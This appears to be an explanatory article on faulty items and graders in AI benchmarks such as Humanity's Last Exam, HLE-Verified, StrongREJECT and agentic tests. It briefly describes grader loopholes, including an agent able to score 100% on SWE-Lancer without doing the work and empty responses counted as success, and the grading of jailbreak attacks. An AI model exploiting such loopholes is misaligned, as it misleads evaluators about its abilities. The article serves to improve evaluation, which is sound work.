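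The two audits chose their items differently, so their percentages aren't comparable. But overly strict tests and missing requirements appeared again in a new set of tasks, as one would expect if the construction rule was the cause. OpenAI similarly explains that developers write tests to check a specific change, often after long discussions, and don't intend them to accept every valid solution.

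Models can sometimes pass a broken item. Both reviews found that some tests were too lenient and that a little under a quarter of the tasks had other faults. If those other faults had made every affected task impossible, no model could have scored much above 76%, but the best one scored 80.3%. That model must have passed some of the affected tasks by guessing, following the project's conventions or remembering the solution.

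OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks to test models. This would change how the tasks are constructed, but OpenAI hasn't published a comparable error rate for tasks made this way. Experts can also introduce errors when they write questions specifically for AI models, as they did in another prominent test.

### How a difficulty filter collects wrong answers

The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI organised Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 academic questions from nearly 1,000 contributors. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), contributors had to try each question on several leading models before submitting it, and it went forward only if the models failed. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes for the best questions. They logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions reached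 human reviewers.

This filter selects difficult questions, but it also selects questions with a wrong answer key, because a model that answers correctly won't match the key. Suppose 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key and no model ever matched one. All 3,500 would pass the filter and make up 27% of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers. The true error rate among the attempts is unknown, but even a small one can become a large one among the questions that pass.

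The reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam could have removed flawed questions, but the rules did not require them to verify a question's full explanation if that would take more than five minutes. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, later checked the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the company found about 29% of the answers incorrect or misleading.

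FutureHouse blamed flawed questions on the incentive to write ones that models would fail. One flawed question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. Scientists have made only five atoms of this element, and some predict that it would be a solid.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports expert disagreement of about 18% on a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, based on the organisers' own check. The figure rose to 25% when one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question. Part of the gap between the organisers' estimate and FutureHouse's therefore comes from how many experts must object before an answer counts as disputed.

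The organisers corrected individual questions. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that by April 2025 they had removed errors found through a public bug bounty, with little effect on models' scores. FutureHouse published its audit after these corrections, so the bounty had missed many disputed answers. FutureHouse released a smaller set of vetted chemistry and biology questions, and the organisers later launched a version of the exam that they update regularly.

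### Repairing all 2,500 questions

The most thorough test of item repair is *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Experts checked every question and answer in Humanity's Last Exam, using repeated attempts by several models as extra evidence. When a question seemed repairable, two teams independently proposed corrections, and other experts chose between them or combined them. The researchers kept 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the written explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score.

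One faulty item concerned a method for generating text quickly, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each word. The task was to say how often the second model would accept the drafted words if the two models were identical. The official answer was less than always, because of rounding differences in the hardware. But the question was about the method itself, under which a model always accepts words drafted by an identical model.

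The table shows some of the results for text-only questions. The last two columns cover questions where the researchers changed the wording or the answer.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Revised questions, original | Revised questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
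| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

For most models, the gain on the whole exam was about 26% of the gain on the revised questions, which implies that about a quarter of the text questions needed a change to their wording or answer. By the same arithmetic, GPT-5.2 scored about 40% on the unrevised questions, well below its 52.5% on the revised ones. This fits the idea that some questions passed the difficulty filter only because their keys were wrong. But the experts had seen models' answers while revising the questions, which may have biased the new keys toward those answers. The unrevised group also includes the uncertain questions, some of which probably still have wrong keys.

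The repair did not change the ranking of the seven models, except to separate two that had tied, so a developer choosing between them would have made the same choice with the faulty exam. But someone using the faulty exam to judge how close the models were to human experts would have underestimated all of them and thought them more overconfident than they were. On the revised questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error, the mismatch between its confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes one of the models tested, but that model gained about as much as the others.

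Even with this effort, the researchers could not settle 28% of the questions. Among the questions they had not cleared at the first stage, they marked about two thirds to three quarters of the answers in physics, engineering and the humanities as uncertain. Every item in a finite test can be checked, but some checks don't produce an answer.

The errors also had patterns that someone repairing one question at a time could miss. Zhai and colleagues found that 94.6% of the faults they identified in the wording of computer science questions concerned formatting or notation. A single step in how contributors entered or converted their text might have caused many of these. The exam's organisers could check this by comparing the original submissions with the published questions.

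### Graders in safety evaluations

Wrong grades in a safety evaluation can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu et al., 2024) reports that many existing jailbreak graders gave an attack credit when the model did not refuse, even if the answer was too vague or inaccurate to help anyone.

The researchers wrote a new rubric that gives a refusal zero and scores any other answer on how specific and convincing it is. The new scores agreed better with human judgements, and many attacks turned out to be much less effective than the older scores had indicated. This was partly because attacks that got past a model's safety training also tended to make its answers worse. A developer relying on the old scores could have spent its time blocking attacks that produced nothing useful. The new rubric was a rule-level fix because it changed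 how every transcript was graded.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) turns known mistakes like these into a checklist for tests in which AI agents carry out tasks. When the researchers applied it to CVE-Bench, which measures whether agents can exploit known security flaws, it reduced the overestimate of the agents' performance by 33%. They also found faults in several other tests:

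- τ-bench, a test of customer service tasks, counted empty responses as successes.
- SWE-Lancer, a test of freelance programming, did not fully separate agents from the correct answers, so an agent could score 100% without doing the work.
- WebArena, a test of using websites, relied on an LLM judge whose accuracy nobody had checked.
- In OSWorld, a test of using a computer, websites had changed since the test's release and broken some graders. Agents' performance on one group of tasks appeared 28% lower as a result.

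The OSWorld fault shows that an item can go wrong after passing every check. A team that has repaired its test set will still need to rerun known correct solutions periodically to see whether the graders accept them. A team can use a checklist before writing any items, but the checklist covers only the kinds of mistake that someone has already recognised.

### Using strong models to find bad items

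Models are now good enough to help with these checks, even where few people could. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics for *TheoPhysEval*, each of which would typically take a world expert up to a day. Unlike Humanity's Last Exam, they did not reject problems because a model could solve them, so a wrong answer key did not make a problem more likely to be selected. They also asked for numerical answers that are hard to guess, which let them grade without an LLM judge.

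OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to have made several errors. The researchers consulted the experts who had supplied those problems and found subtle mistakes in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected their solutions, the model's answers were right in every one of these cases, and its final score was 49 out of 50. No model solved the remaining problem, whose solution depends partly on stretching the terms in the question.

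A strong model's failures are useful because a larger share of them come from the test. Suppose a fraction f of the items have wrong keys, and a model gives the truly correct answer to a share a of all questions. If it never matches a wrong key, then:

share of failures caused by the key = f / [f + (1 − f)(1 − a)]

If 5% of a test's items have wrong answer keys, those keys cause about 10% of the failures for a model that answers half of the questions correctly, and about 72% for a model that answers 98% correctly. In a test of 1,000 items, reviewers would find all 50 wrong keys by reading only the second model's 69 failures.

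When reviewers recheck only the items a model fails, they miss those where the model makes the same mistake as the answer key, because these are scored as correct. Their corrections can also only raise the model's score. A model is unlikely to match a wrong key by accident on the numerical answers in TheoPhysEval, but accidental matches are more likely with multiple-choice questions and LLM judges. A team can estimate what it has missed by having experts also check a random sample of the items the model passed.

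An automated analysis of the answers also found two problems that did not specify a convention, so more than one answer was valid. Chandra and colleagues widened the grading key to accept the conventions models had used. This item-level patch makes the existing scores fairer, but a future model could choose another valid convention and lose the point. Stating the convention in the question would prevent that, but the researchers would then have to rerun earlier models on the new wording before comparing scores.
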